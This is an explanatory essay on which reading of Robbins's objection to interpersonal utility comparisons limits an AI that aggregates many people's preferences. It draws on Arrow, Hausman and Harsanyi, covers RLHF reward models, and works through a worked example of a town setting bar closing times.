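# Which objection to comparing people's utilities limits an AI that combines many people's preferences

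## The objection, its three readings and the AI's task

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a statement that compares one person's utility level, gain or loss with another person's. Economists use "utility" to mean how well things go for someone, though they and philosophers dispute whether it should mean pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else. People make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they give up a seat on a bus or decide what to cook for guests. An AI system that acts for many people has to make them too, explicitly or in effect.

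Suppose a town asks an AI system to recommend whether the bars along its river should all close at ten, midnight or two in the morning. Ana, a nurse who gets up at five, wants ten, while Ben, who plays in a band, wants two. They agree on how each closing time would affect noise, the bars' takings and hours of sleep, so learning more about these effects won't resolve their disagreement. Whatever the AI recommends, someone will lose, and defending the recommendation means weighing that loss against someone else's gain.

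Many economists hold that science cannot support that last step. The view owes most to Lionel Robbins, who taught at the London School of Economics and argued for it through the 1930s. How much the objection limits an AI depends on which form it takes, and Robbins gave three within a few pages.

### Robbins's argument

Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, objected to a popular argument for taxing the rich. The argument relies on the law of diminishing marginal utility, which is that the more people have of a thing, the less they value a little more of it. Applied to income, the law is taken to mean that an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving the pound from rich to poor raises total utility, provided the transfer does not shrink production. Robbins accepted the law for a single person but objected to using it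 to compare two people, because it describes how one person ranks different uses of a pound and does not connect that ranking to anyone else's.

Robbins illustrated this with two disputes. In the first, two observers disagree about whether a man prefers n to m at certain prices. They can settle it by asking him, or by offering him the choice and watching. In the second, they disagree about how the satisfaction A gets from an income of £1,000 compares with the satisfaction B gets from £2,000. Asking doesn't settle this, since A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction, and a blood test would measure only their blood. "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people," Robbins concluded. On his view, if a member of a high caste insisted that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a lower caste did, his opponents could call the claim hateful,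 but they could not show that it was wrong.

Robbins knew that people make these comparisons daily. Their assumptions vary across times and places, which he took as a sign that the assumptions were conventions. He argued separately that even if economists could add up satisfactions, it would not follow that anyone ought to increase the total.

Critics attacked this part of the book more than any other. In the preface to the second edition of *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1935), Robbins replied that comparing or adding up different people's satisfactions involves "judgments of value rather than judgments of fact". He wrote that he had left the section unaltered apart from a few supplementary remarks, but he had also reworded a sentence. In 1932 he wrote that in our hearts we do not believe men to be "equally capable of satisfaction". In 1935 he wrote instead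 that we do not regard different men's satisfactions from similar means as "equally valuable". The change shifts the sentence from how much people feel towards how much their feelings should count, though "from similar means" allows either reading. An AI that weighs Ana's preferences against Ben's has to treat these as separate questions.

In 1938 Robbins replied to the economist Roy Harrod in a short comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997), and called the practical implications of their differences "very slender". Robbins did not oppose comparing people's utilities. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes passages from the comment in which he describes his own "provisional utilitarianism" and says he found most political calculations that fail to treat people as equals morally revolting. He wanted economists who claim that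 a policy raises social welfare to state that the claim assumes people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. He held that this premise came from outside economics and that "its justification is more ethical than scientific". Hammond (2012), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*, quotes Robbins similarly describing his own comparisons as "more like judgments of value" than judgments of verifiable fact.

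### Three objections under one name

On the meaninglessness reading, there is no fact about how one person's utility compares with another's. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 work shaped the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective ones, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in List (2002), *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*). *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* turns the point against Robbins himself. It argues that nobody can assume people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, even as an ethical postulate, because "equal" needs a unit and satisfaction has none. If that is right, neither data nor moral argument would help the AI compare people's utilities, because there would be nothing to measure or argue about.

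A definition would help. The economist T. W. Hutchison offered the outline of one in 1938, as Scarantino recounts in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*: define the comparison through people's observable reactions to stimuli, and it becomes as testable as anything else in economics. The trouble is that anyone can define a word. Robbins's remark about blood applies here too, since a definition that makes the comparison testable may also make it a comparison of something nobody was asking about. (The philosopher Daniel Hausman's argument that comparisons are possible only if utility means satisfied preferences belongs to this dispute over definitions.)

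On the unknowability reading, there may be a fact about how people's utilities compare, but no evidence can reveal it. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* attributes a view of this kind to most economists, that every mind is inscrutable to every other. The phrase goes back to W. S. Jevons, in an 1871 passage that opens Levy and Peart's *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (2016). Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but that if the ratio was the same "in all directions", nobody could ever discover the difference. If Ana feels everything, pleasures and pains alike, a thousand times more strongly than Ben, both sides of every trade-off she faces are larger by the same factor. Her choices are therefore the same as they would be without the extra intensity, and can't reveal it. Later proofs make the point general. Answering Jevons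 requires evidence other than choices, or a reason to think that people do not differ in this uniform way.

List's terms distinguish the two readings. Evidence underdetermines a claim when it is consistent with both that claim and a rival. The claim is indeterminate if, in addition, there is no independent fact about which rival is correct. Underdetermination alone is common. W. V. Quine, the philosopher from whom List takes the distinction, thought that all possible observations underdetermine physics, but he did not conclude that physics has no facts. Lindley Fraser made the milder complaint against Robbins in 1932, which Scarantino also reports, that uncertainty of this sort runs through all social relations, so economists should not make too much of it here. This is a reply to the claim that comparisons are uncertain, but not to Jevons's claim that no observation would favour one ratio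 over another.

On the normativity reading, an interpersonal comparison is a value judgment or rests on one. Saying that Ana's loss outweighs Ben's gain then means taking a position on how the town should treat them. Measurements might inform that position, but justifying it would take an ethical argument. Philosophers and economists still dispute whether the comparison is a value judgment. Scarantino notes that Robbins blurred the distinction between a convention and a value judgment, calling the assumption of comparability conventional in the *Essay* but a judgment of value in the 1935 preface. Robbins had already moved from "conventional valuation" to "essentially normative" in consecutive sentences in 1932. But the two differ, because a tax office can adopt equal capacity for satisfaction as a convenient convention without thinking it true or just.

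The philosopher Hilary Putnam credited Robbins with persuading economists that comparisons of utility are "meaningless", but Mises Wire objects that he said no such thing. Robbins's text mostly supports Mises Wire. He complained of assumptions that nobody can verify, "whether they are true or false", and a meaningless sentence is neither. He seems to have started from the view that comparisons are unknowable and concluded that they are normative, reasoning that if no test can settle a comparison, whoever settles it must be making a value judgment. That inference is shaky, because a claim can be untestable without being a value judgment. A guess about what a particular Roman senator ate on a particular morning is one example.

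Some of the readings are also incompatible. If there is no fact about whether Ana loses more than Ben gains, the AI can't be ignorant of it, so the unknowability reading doesn't apply. A reply therefore has to address the particular objection a critic has in mind. For example, a better brain scan would not answer someone who thinks the comparison is an ethical stance, nor would a moral theory help someone who wants to know what the words mean.

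### Utility functions and the weighted sum

Where the objection applies to an AI depends on what the AI would have to know. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number. The dispute is partly about what else, if anything, the numbers measure.

An ordinal utility function represents only the order of the options. Ana's values for closing times of ten o'clock, midnight and two could be 10, 4 and 0 or 1,000, 999 and 0, and both sets would represent the same ordinal preferences. A cardinal function also represents the relative size of the gaps between one person's values. With values of 10, 4 and 0, Ana gains one and a half times as much when the closing time moves from midnight to ten as when it moves from two to midnight. Her zero and unit are still arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so adding a constant to all her values or multiplying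 them all by a positive number preserves both the order and the relative size of the gaps.

List distinguishes two kinds of comparison between people. A comparison of levels says, for example, that "Ana's utility if the bars close at midnight is at least as great as Ben's if they close at ten". A comparison of units concerns gains and losses, as in "Ana gains three times as much from the earlier hour as Ben loses". In List's formal treatment, either kind of statement is meaningful only if it stays true under every change of numbers that the scale permits. If Ana's scale and Ben's may be stretched independently, neither kind is meaningful, even when both utility functions are cardinal. This sense of "meaningful" is narrower than Arrow's remark suggests. It concerns the information in a given set of numbers, which might leave out a fact about Ana and Ben.

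An AI that wants one score for each option can use a weighted sum:

score(x) = Σ_i m_i × c_i × u_i(x)

Here x is an option, the sum runs over every person i, and u_i(x) is person i's own utility number for x. The conversion factor c_i is the number of units on a shared scale that equal one unit on person i's scale. The moral weight m_i is how much a gain to person i should count once gains are on the shared scale.

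Suppose that the AI has learned cardinal utilities for Ana and Ben, that each person has a moral weight of 1, and that only the conversion factors are uncertain.

| Closing time | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Score with equal factors | Score if Ana's factor is 3 and Ben's is 1 | Score if Ana's factor is 1 and Ben's is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Midnight | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 28 |
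| Two | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Each closing time wins under one set of factors, although Ana's and Ben's own preferences are the same in every column. Adding 100 to all of Ana's values raises every option's score by the same amount, so the winner does not change. The AI therefore has to compare units, meaning how much a gain or loss for Ana counts against one for Ben, but it does not have to compare levels, meaning whether Ana is better off than Ben.

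The table would look the same if the 3 were a moral weight, because only the product of m_i and c_i enters the score. The 3 could be a claim that Ana suffers three times as much per unit of her scale, a decision by the town that a nurse's sleep should count triple, or a mix of the two. The meaninglessness and unknowability readings apply to c_i. The normativity reading clearly applies to m_i and, in the form Robbins gave it in 1935, to c_i as well. His separate point about "ought" applies to the whole line, because nothing obliges the town to want the highest sum.

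An AI could try to avoid comparing people's utilities, as economists who accepted Robbins's objection did. According to Scarantino, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 approving a policy if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they ever pay. On this test, the bars may stay open until two if Ben and his friends could compensate Ana for her lost sleep, even though they never do. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can approve a change and then approve its reversal, and Ian Little argued in 1950 that recommending whatever passes is itself a value judgment. The AI could instead use only each person's own ranking, but, as List explains, Arrow proved that no procedure can turn ordinal, non-comparable utilities into a collective ranking and satisfy a short list of minimal conditions, although some procedures satisfy them once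 utilities are comparable. An AI that refuses to compare utilities must therefore give up one of those conditions.

### Where a language model combines preferences

A chatbot's developers combine people's preferences when they train it, although nobody enters moral weights directly. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. Its developers then adjust its behaviour using human judgments. In the standard method, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers use a large collection of these picks to train a reward model, a second model that scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

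The developers combine people's preferences when they fit the reward model. Some people like blunt answers to medical questions and others want gentle ones, but an ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, fitted to everybody's picks together. A single pick records which answer a person preferred, but not how much it mattered to them. The result also depends on whom the developers hired, how many pairs each person judged and how the fitting procedure treats disagreement. These choices serve as m_i and c_i, whether or not anyone thought of them that way.

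### When a reading constrains the AI

An objection can be correct and still make no difference to what an AI should do. Here, a reading of Robbins's objection constrains the AI if it leaves open a choice that no data the AI could gather would settle. A gap that remains because a survey was too small or too expensive does not count, since a larger survey would fill it. A constrained AI can still act, but somebody has to supply a definition, an assumption or a value that the evidence does not provide.

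The test applies to choices, so it doesn't require a full measurement of anyone's utility. With the numbers in the table, midnight wins whenever Ana's combined weight, m_i times c_i, is between one half and four thirds of Ben's. If the town has settled on equal moral weights and good evidence places the ratio of the conversion factors between 0.8 and 1.2, the AI can recommend midnight even if the exact ratio can never be known. If every observation fits a ratio of 0.4 as well as it fits a ratio of 2, then either two o'clock or ten o'clock could still be the best choice, and more observations of the same kind will not show which.

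## Deciding which quantity to compare

Before an AI can weigh Ana's loss against Ben's gain, its designer has to decide which quantity to compare. The numbers in the weighted sum could stand for how high a closing time comes in each person's ranking, how strongly each of them prefers it, how it would make them feel, how well their lives would go, or what it would leave them able to do. This choice is about what the town wants the AI to serve, so measuring Ana and Ben more closely will not settle it. The normativity reading therefore applies from the start, and whether the other two apply depends on the quantity the designer picks.

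### Five candidates

The least informative candidate is position in a preference ranking, which is all that an ordinal utility function records. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain that such positions are hard to compare because each person has a separate ranking and nothing in one obviously connects it to another. They accept that some comparisons between people are true. For example, someone who gives five dollars towards a mosquito net loses far less than the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain. But they question whether two separate rankings could make a statement like that true. The meaninglessness reading applies to this candidate.

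Strength of preference would show that Ana cares more about ten o'clock than Ben cares about two, which a ranking can't show. As *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out, people's choices are not enough to determine how their strengths of preference compare, so whether they can be compared depends on what strength is. Vlaovic (2006), in *Utility Comparisons Naturalized*, argues that it is a fact about the brain. He adopts the philosopher Tim Schroeder's theory of desire and bases comparisons on the process that neuroscientists call learning. If he is right, there is a fact about whose preference is stronger that the AI may not know, and the unknowability reading applies. But a preference may be strong only in relation to the same person's other preferences, in which case it makes no sense to ask whether Ana's is stronger than Ben's.

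A designer could also define a unit of preference strength. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* proposes the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. If Ana can detect more steps between her best and worst closing times than Ben can between his, she has more at stake by this measure. The paper argues that such comparisons are meaningful but does not recommend basing policy on them.

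Jevons and Robbins worried about comparing felt satisfaction. Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, urged economists to overcome their bias towards preference and return to felt satisfaction. Greaves and Lederman note that someone who identifies well-being with pleasure can base comparisons on, for example, similarities between brain states. There would then be a fact about who feels more, but the unknowability reading of the objection would still apply. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, says, for example, that he cannot tell whether he is happier with his life than the man who has just walked past his table.

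According to objective-list theories, well-being includes goods such as understanding, accomplishment, close relationships and freedom, whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. An AI could observe some of these goods, such as whether Ana still has time to see her friends, but not how much friendship makes up for a lost night's sleep, because that rate is part of the theory of what makes a life good. The normativity reading therefore applies again, this time to the weights given to the items on the list. The unknowability reading also applies again to any item that consists of feelings.

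The last candidate replaces utility with resources or with capabilities, the economist Amartya Sen's term for what a person is able to do and be. List observes that comparing incomes, or access to health care and education, raises no problem of principle, though income may be the wrong thing to compare. The AI could count the hours of quiet that Ana gets before her shift and the paid evenings that Ben gets with his band. The meaninglessness and unknowability readings have little force against such counts. But someone still has to decide how many quiet hours are worth one paid evening, and explain why the AI should ignore how much Ana and Ben want these things.

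### Hausman's argument

AI designers often start with preferences because people reveal them by choosing. Daniel Hausman argued in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1995 that preferences cannot provide the comparisons that morality needs. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Grilo, 2026) contains a summary of Hausman's article written by the AI model Claude, and Hausman said he thought the summary was accurate.

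Hausman argues against the theory that people are well off to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Hausman takes literally the economists' remark that utility just represents preference. On that view, a utility number indicates only where an option stands in a preference ranking.

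If utility is ordinal, nobody can compare the sizes of Ana's own gains, let alone compare them with Ben's. Levels can be compared across people only as top, bottom or somewhere in between. If the bars close at midnight, counting the options above and below midnight on each person's list doesn't settle whether Ana is higher up her ranking than Ben is up his, because the count depends on how finely someone divides the options, such as whether a closing time of 12:01 is a separate one. Once the lists include gambles, infinitely many options lie above and below any middle position. Hausman adds that even a successful count would be morally irrelevant, because it would depend on how many possibilities each person happened to have imagined.

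Arrow had suggested a way out, which economists call extended sympathy. It uses a single ranking of person-and-situation pairs. For example, being Ana with the bars open until two might rank below being Ben with them shut at ten. Hausman asks whose ranking this is. A bystander might prefer to be Ana because nursing is noble, which has no bearing on who is better off. Another might prefer to be Ben because Ben seems better off, but that preference already depends on a comparison of their well-being, so it cannot be the basis for one. Greaves and Lederman are more willing to grant that people have such preferences. They object that a theory of well-being based on these preferences must override what individuals prefer for their own lives, leave a vast number of comparisons unanswered, or accept other odd commitments about how preferences determine what is better for people.

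Hausman next allows utility to be cardinal. This helps only if the scale has a top and a bottom, because otherwise the distance above and below every option is infinite for everybody. If it has both, he argues, the only correct comparison is the zero-one rule, which sets each person's best option at 1 and worst at 0. The scale covers everything a person has conceived of, so a ten o'clock closing time would probably score well below 1 for Ana, who can imagine things she would like more.

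Hausman argues for the zero-one rule from what preference satisfaction is, whereas others had defended the rule as a fair way to treat people. If Ana and Ben are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfaction, so anyone who insists that Ana's bottom is lower is comparing some other quantity. He supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose Ana, at the top of her ranking, is worse off than Ben at the top of his, and her preferences then change to match his while she stays at the top. It follows both that her welfare has not changed, because her preferences are as fully satisfied as before, and that it has risen, because she is now identical to Ben in every respect relevant to the theory.

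The last step in Hausman's argument is moral. The economist Peter Hammond had objected that a policy giving everyone 90 per cent of their maximum benefits greedy people far more than undemanding ones. The rule also makes people who are good at imagining bliss worse off, since their maximum is further away. Hausman accepts these complaints but takes them to count against the theory that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences. If the only correct way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied is morally unacceptable, and morality cannot do without comparing people's good, then the theory is false. He thinks Robbins was right to deny that ordinal levels are comparable, but for the wrong reasons, since the denial doesn't depend on the privacy of minds or the need for value judgments.

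Weintraub (1996), in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a note on Hausman's article, argues that he fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences. She does not dispute his claim that the rule is unfair, but she questions the principle that a theory of well-being is untenable if it does not allow ethically acceptable comparisons. If that principle is correct, she argues, it can also undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. Theories based on pleasure seem vulnerable, at least for anyone who shares Jevons's doubts, because they would also fail to supply usable comparisons. It would be odd to conclude from this that pleasure is no part of a good life.

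Recent work gives a separate reason to doubt that the zero-one rule is the only option. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, construct shared units from ordinal preferences alone. They look for some good, real or abstract, such that adding t units of it raises everyone's utility number by exactly t:

u_i(x with t more units) = u_i(x) + t, for every person i

If one good works in this way for everybody, it can serve as a common measure. Suppose an hour of free time is always worth £10 to Ana and £30 to Ben. Ana would pay £30 to have the bars close at ten instead of two, and Ben would pay £45 to have them close at two instead of ten. Ben has more at stake measured in pounds, but Ana has more at stake measured in free time, since she would give up three hours and he would give up only one and a half.

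Pounds and hours both fit the same preferences, and Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between such units requires further economic or normative considerations. They don't claim that the resulting numbers measure what anyone feels. For people whose choices between gambles follow the standard theory, giving everyone's utilities the same range is only one of several admissible choices of unit. Hausman could reply that pounds and hours measure what people would trade, not how far the world matches their wishes. That seems right, but it need not matter to a town that cares about trade-offs.

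Designers sometimes hope to repair the theory by counting only the preferences that people would have if they were rational and well informed. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying even these preferences does not constitute well-being. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, disagrees, so the dispute is still open. Better information might change what Ana wants, but it would not by itself put her ranking and Ben's on a common scale.

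### What more data could find

Suppose an AI has watched every choice that Ana and Ben ever made and can predict the rest perfectly. If utility is only an index of preference, the AI now knows everything there is to know about their utilities. There is still no fact about whether midnight has higher utility for Ana than ten o'clock has for Ben, so the AI isn't missing any knowledge. It is therefore limited by the meaninglessness reading of the objection, not the unknowability reading, and more data won't help. Someone has to define the comparison, for example with the zero-one rule or a common unit. The AI can then calculate, but people can still dispute whether the definition is a good one.

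If the numbers instead stand for felt satisfaction, there is plausibly a fact about whether Ana's exhaustion is worse than Ben's disappointment. The same perfect record of choices may not reveal that fact, for the reason Jevons gave, though another kind of data might.

A designer can easily move between these two views without noticing. Sevilla notes that someone might rely on choices because mental states are inaccessible or because they are unnecessary. Only the second reason fits the pure index view. He imagines John, who is depressed in the situation he would choose over all others, and another man who is happy in his own first choice. Under the zero-one rule they are equally well off, and someone who could read both their minds would learn nothing relevant. A designer who would want the AI to take John's depression into account does not hold the index view. That designer treats choices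 as evidence of something else, and the AI can misread that evidence.

The same ambiguity may explain part of a disagreement between disciplines. In *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, slides for a Harvard course in autumn 2025, Kopec and Wang contrast computer scientists, who often assume that people's utilities are comparable, with economists, who often deny it. They quote a 2021 computer science paper in which the existence of comparable cardinal utilities "is rarely disputed", and an economist who in 2022 called such comparisons "scientifically impossible". The economist meant only positions on a preference scale, so the denial does not cover felt satisfaction or hours of sleep. One computer science problem on the slides is where to place a facility that many people will use. Distance can serve as a common unit for that problem, but Kopec and Wang do not count physical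 distance, happiness or money as utility.

Their class exercise illustrates the difference. Students gave four snacks numbers between 0 and 1 that had to add up to 1. Later, without looking at the numbers, each group tried to agree on whose favourite snack would be best for its owner. In the worked example, the group used facts about diets and tastes to rank the snacks, and put a vegan's snack bar first. The instructors then asked whether the original numbers agreed with that ranking. There was little reason to expect agreement, because a student who liked two snacks equally and nothing else had to give each of them 0.5, while one who liked a single snack could give it 1, regardless of who would enjoy a favourite more.

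### Changing the target

Some AI researchers would give up preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences vary with context and over time. A utility function can also hide that someone finds two options incomparable. They propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system.

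Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when annotators pick the more truthful of two answers, they are typically applying a standard, not reporting what they would like for themselves. If two annotators disagree about whether a drug dose is correct, the developer needs to know which of them is more reliable, not how their utilities compare. For judgments of this kind, the new target removes the need to compare utilities.

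The problem of comparing people's utilities arises again when a standard has to divide benefits and burdens between people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a good assistant also respects the preferences of people other than its user, and the standard has to specify how far. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives more weight to the preference of someone who would fall severely ill if another person didn't wear a mask than to the preference of that other person, who would find the mask inconvenient. The authors accept that such comparisons are sometimes possible but hold that each needs a further normative justification, which utility theory cannot provide. One alternative they mention for serious disagreements is to give all the weight to whoever has the strongest preference against an outcome. To apply that rule, an AI would have to know whose preference is strongest, which it cannot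 determine from people's choices alone.

If Ana and Ben negotiate and both accept midnight, the AI can follow their agreement without anyone comparing their utilities. If they do not agree, whoever writes the standard has to decide whose objection matters more or adopt a rule, such as a veto for residents. A veto spares the AI from making the comparison for each recommendation, but the town would still have to justify giving the veto to Ana's side of the river and not to the bars.

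## What rankings and gambles leave open

A town that would rather not give people vetoes may hope that data can show whose loss is greater. In the most favourable case, the AI knows every choice that Ana and Ben would ever make, with no mistakes. List works through idealised cases like this because incomplete or faulty evidence can't settle a question that perfect evidence leaves open.

### From choices to numbers

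Suppose first that the AI knows how Ana and Ben each rank every option. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a utility function can represent a ranking if the ranking covers every pair of options and never runs in a circle, and the options could be listed one by one. The function is only ordinal, since changing its numbers in any way that preserves their order gives another function that represents the ranking just as well.

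Gambles reveal more about Ana's preferences than a ranking does. The AI can offer her a choice between a certain midnight closing and a draw that gives ten o'clock with probability p and two o'clock otherwise. She takes the draw if p is close to 1, and midnight if p is close to 0. If she has no preference between them when p is 0.4, the AI can give ten a value of 1, two a value of 0 and midnight a value of 0.4, which is the average value of the draw.

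The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when this method works. Ana's ranking of gambles has to be complete and free of circles, and no option may be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Also, if she prefers one option to another, she must still prefer it when somebody mixes both with the same chance of a third. Her ranking then has a utility function that satisfies

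u(x with probability p, otherwise y) = p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(y)

The only other functions that represent her ranking in this way have the form a + b × u, where b is positive. So gambles make Ana's utility cardinal. But the theorem applies to one person at a time and doesn't connect the b in Ana's function with the b in Ben's. Comparisons of levels and units therefore remain underdetermined, as List points out, however many gambles the AI observes.

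### One unknown number

Suppose the town now has four plans to choose from. Under plan x, the bars close at ten. Under plan y, they stay open until two and the town pays for soundproof windows. Plan z is plan y without the windows. Plan w also lets the bars stay open until two but bans live music, which the bars replace with equally loud recordings.

Ben cares only about whether his band can play late. Ana would love the quiet of plan x and expects little from the windows. She is indifferent between getting y for certain and a draw that gives a one-in-ten chance of x and otherwise z. If we set each person's worst plan at 0 and best at 1, their preferences between gambles give the values below. Let one unit on Ben's scale count as k units on Ana's, and let the town give both people the same moral weight.

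| Plan | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Sum in Ana's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| x: close at ten | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y: close at two, with windows | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 + k |
| z: close at two, no windows | 0 | 1 | k |
| w: close at two, no live music | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan x beats y when 1 is greater than 0.1 + k, so x has the highest sum when k is below 0.9 and y does when k is above 0.9. They tie when k is 0.9.

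Every positive k fits everything that Ana and Ben would choose. If k is 0.5, Ben's values in Ana's units are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If k is 20, they are 0, 20, 20 and 0. In either case Ben takes whichever gamble gives him the better chance of y or z, so Jevons's point about uniform differences in intensity holds for gambles too. Ana's values don't change at all. An AI that has watched a million of their choices knows no more about k than one that has watched just enough to fill in the table. (Real choices waver, and some methods treat the wavering as a measure of intensity, but a perfect record of settled preferences contains none.)

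Asking Ana to choose on Ben's behalf wouldn't help either. If she picked y over x out of consideration for him, the AI would learn how much weight she gives to his evening, which may be too much or too little.

The choices do rule out two of the plans. Ana prefers y to z and Ben is indifferent, so y is better than z whatever k is, and x is better than w for the same reason. To choose between x and y, the AI only has to know whether k is above or below 0.9. Sen (1999) recommended rough comparisons of this kind in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*. He argued that quite limited comparisons are often enough for a social decision. For example, nobody needs an exact scale to accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. In the town's case, a confident judgement that k is at least 2 would be enough to choose between x and y. But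 Ana's and Ben's choices don't justify even that rough judgement, since they fit a k of 0.01 as well as a k of 100.

People's choices also don't settle how their levels of utility compare. Suppose the town wants to protect whoever ends up worse off, a rule economists call maximin. With the numbers in the table, y wins, because the lower of the two values is 0.1 under y and 0 under every other plan. But the zeros are arbitrary, so the AI can add 5 to all of one person's values and the numbers will still fit the same choices. If it adds 5 to Ben's values, Ana is worse off under every plan and x wins. If it adds 5 to Ana's values instead, Ben is worse off under every plan, and y and z tie.

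### Arrow's theorem

An AI might try to do without k and combine the rankings directly. Sen notes that this makes its task much like running a vote. Majority voting can leave the AI with no best plan. If one resident ranks three plans x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x and a third ranks them z, x, y, then one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and another prefers z to x.

Arrow proved that every other rule has some fault as well, when there are at least two people and at least three options. In List's version, a rule takes everyone's utility functions and returns one ranking of the options, complete and free of circles. It has to return the same ranking whenever two sets of utility functions carry the same information. Arrow's theorem says that if the functions are ordinal and nobody can compare them between people, no rule meets all four of these conditions:

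- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any utility functions people might have.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone has more utility under one option than under another, the rule ranks that option higher.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail.

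List sets out what happens when the AI has more information. The main cases are these, with an example of a rule that works in each:

| What the AI can compare between people | Does any rule meet all four conditions? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with ordinal utilities | No | None |
| Nothing, with cardinal utilities | No | None |
| Which side of a shared zero each person is on | Yes | Count the people above zero and let one fixed person break ties |
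| Levels | Yes | Rank options by the utility of whoever is worst off |
| Units | Yes | Rank options by the sum of utilities |

The shared zero is a point that means the same thing for everyone, such as the line between lives with more pleasure than pain and lives with more pain than pleasure. The example beside it would be a poor way to run a town, which shows how little Arrow's conditions require. Sen emphasizes the case in the levels row, where an AI that can compare levels escapes Arrow's theorem even if utilities are only ordinal.

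Cardinal utilities make no difference on their own. Sen proved this in 1970 and remarked that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", as Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, recalls. The reason is independence. Suppose Ana's values for x and y are 1 and 0.1. Since her zero and unit are arbitrary, the AI could just as well write 1,000 and 0, or 0.001 and 0, and the rule has to treat all of these alike. It can therefore use only the fact that Ana prefers x to y. The size of the gap between x and y is meaningful only relative to another of her gaps, such as the one between y and z, and under independence the rule cannot use z when it ranks x against y. So the rule cannot use the extra information that the AI extracted from gambles.

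An AI can keep this information by giving up independence. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a person ranks below it, then adds up everyone's points. It needs only rankings and meets Arrow's other conditions. Many social choice theorists conclude that comparisons of welfare are not necessary. Baccelli agrees on a narrow reading of "necessary" but argues that such rules compare people in another way. The Borda count compares where options fall in different people's rankings, and other rules measure each person's gain against that person's own best and worst options. In effect, such a rule supplies a k, which whoever picks the rule has to defend.

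Baccelli also describes an escape that keeps independence. If each person has a meaningful zero and every utility is above it, the AI can multiply utilities instead of adding them. Doubling all of Ben's values then doubles every product, which leaves the order unchanged, so k no longer matters. But gambles leave the zero as arbitrary as the unit. If Ana's and Ben's zeros each lie one unit below their worst plan, y has the highest product, 2.2 against 2 for x. If Ana's zero instead lies a tenth of a unit below her worst plan, x has the highest product, 1.1 against 0.4 for y.

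### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding utilities in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Utilitarians had long told people to maximise the sum of everyone's good, but philosophers such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took the summing for granted, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Harsanyi derived it from conditions on gambles, which Greaves states precisely in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. In the AI's case, the conditions are that each person's ranking of gambles satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the AI's own ranking does too, and that the AI respects a Pareto condition. Under the Pareto condition, if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, the AI ranks it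 at least as high, and if it is also better for someone, the AI ranks it higher.

It follows that the AI ranks gambles as if by the formula

V(g) = Σ_i a_i × EU_i(g)

where EU_i(g) is person i's expected utility from gamble g, meaning the average of i's utilities weighted by their probabilities, and a_i is a weight.

If two gambles give Ana the same expected utility and also give Ben the same expected utility, each gamble is at least as good as the other for both of them, so the AI must rank them equally. Its score can therefore depend only on Ana's expected utility and Ben's. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two gambles. The AI's score must be halfway too, since the AI also values gambles by their average, and the same reasoning applies to any other odds. The score must therefore be a weighted sum of Ana's and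 Ben's expected utilities, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

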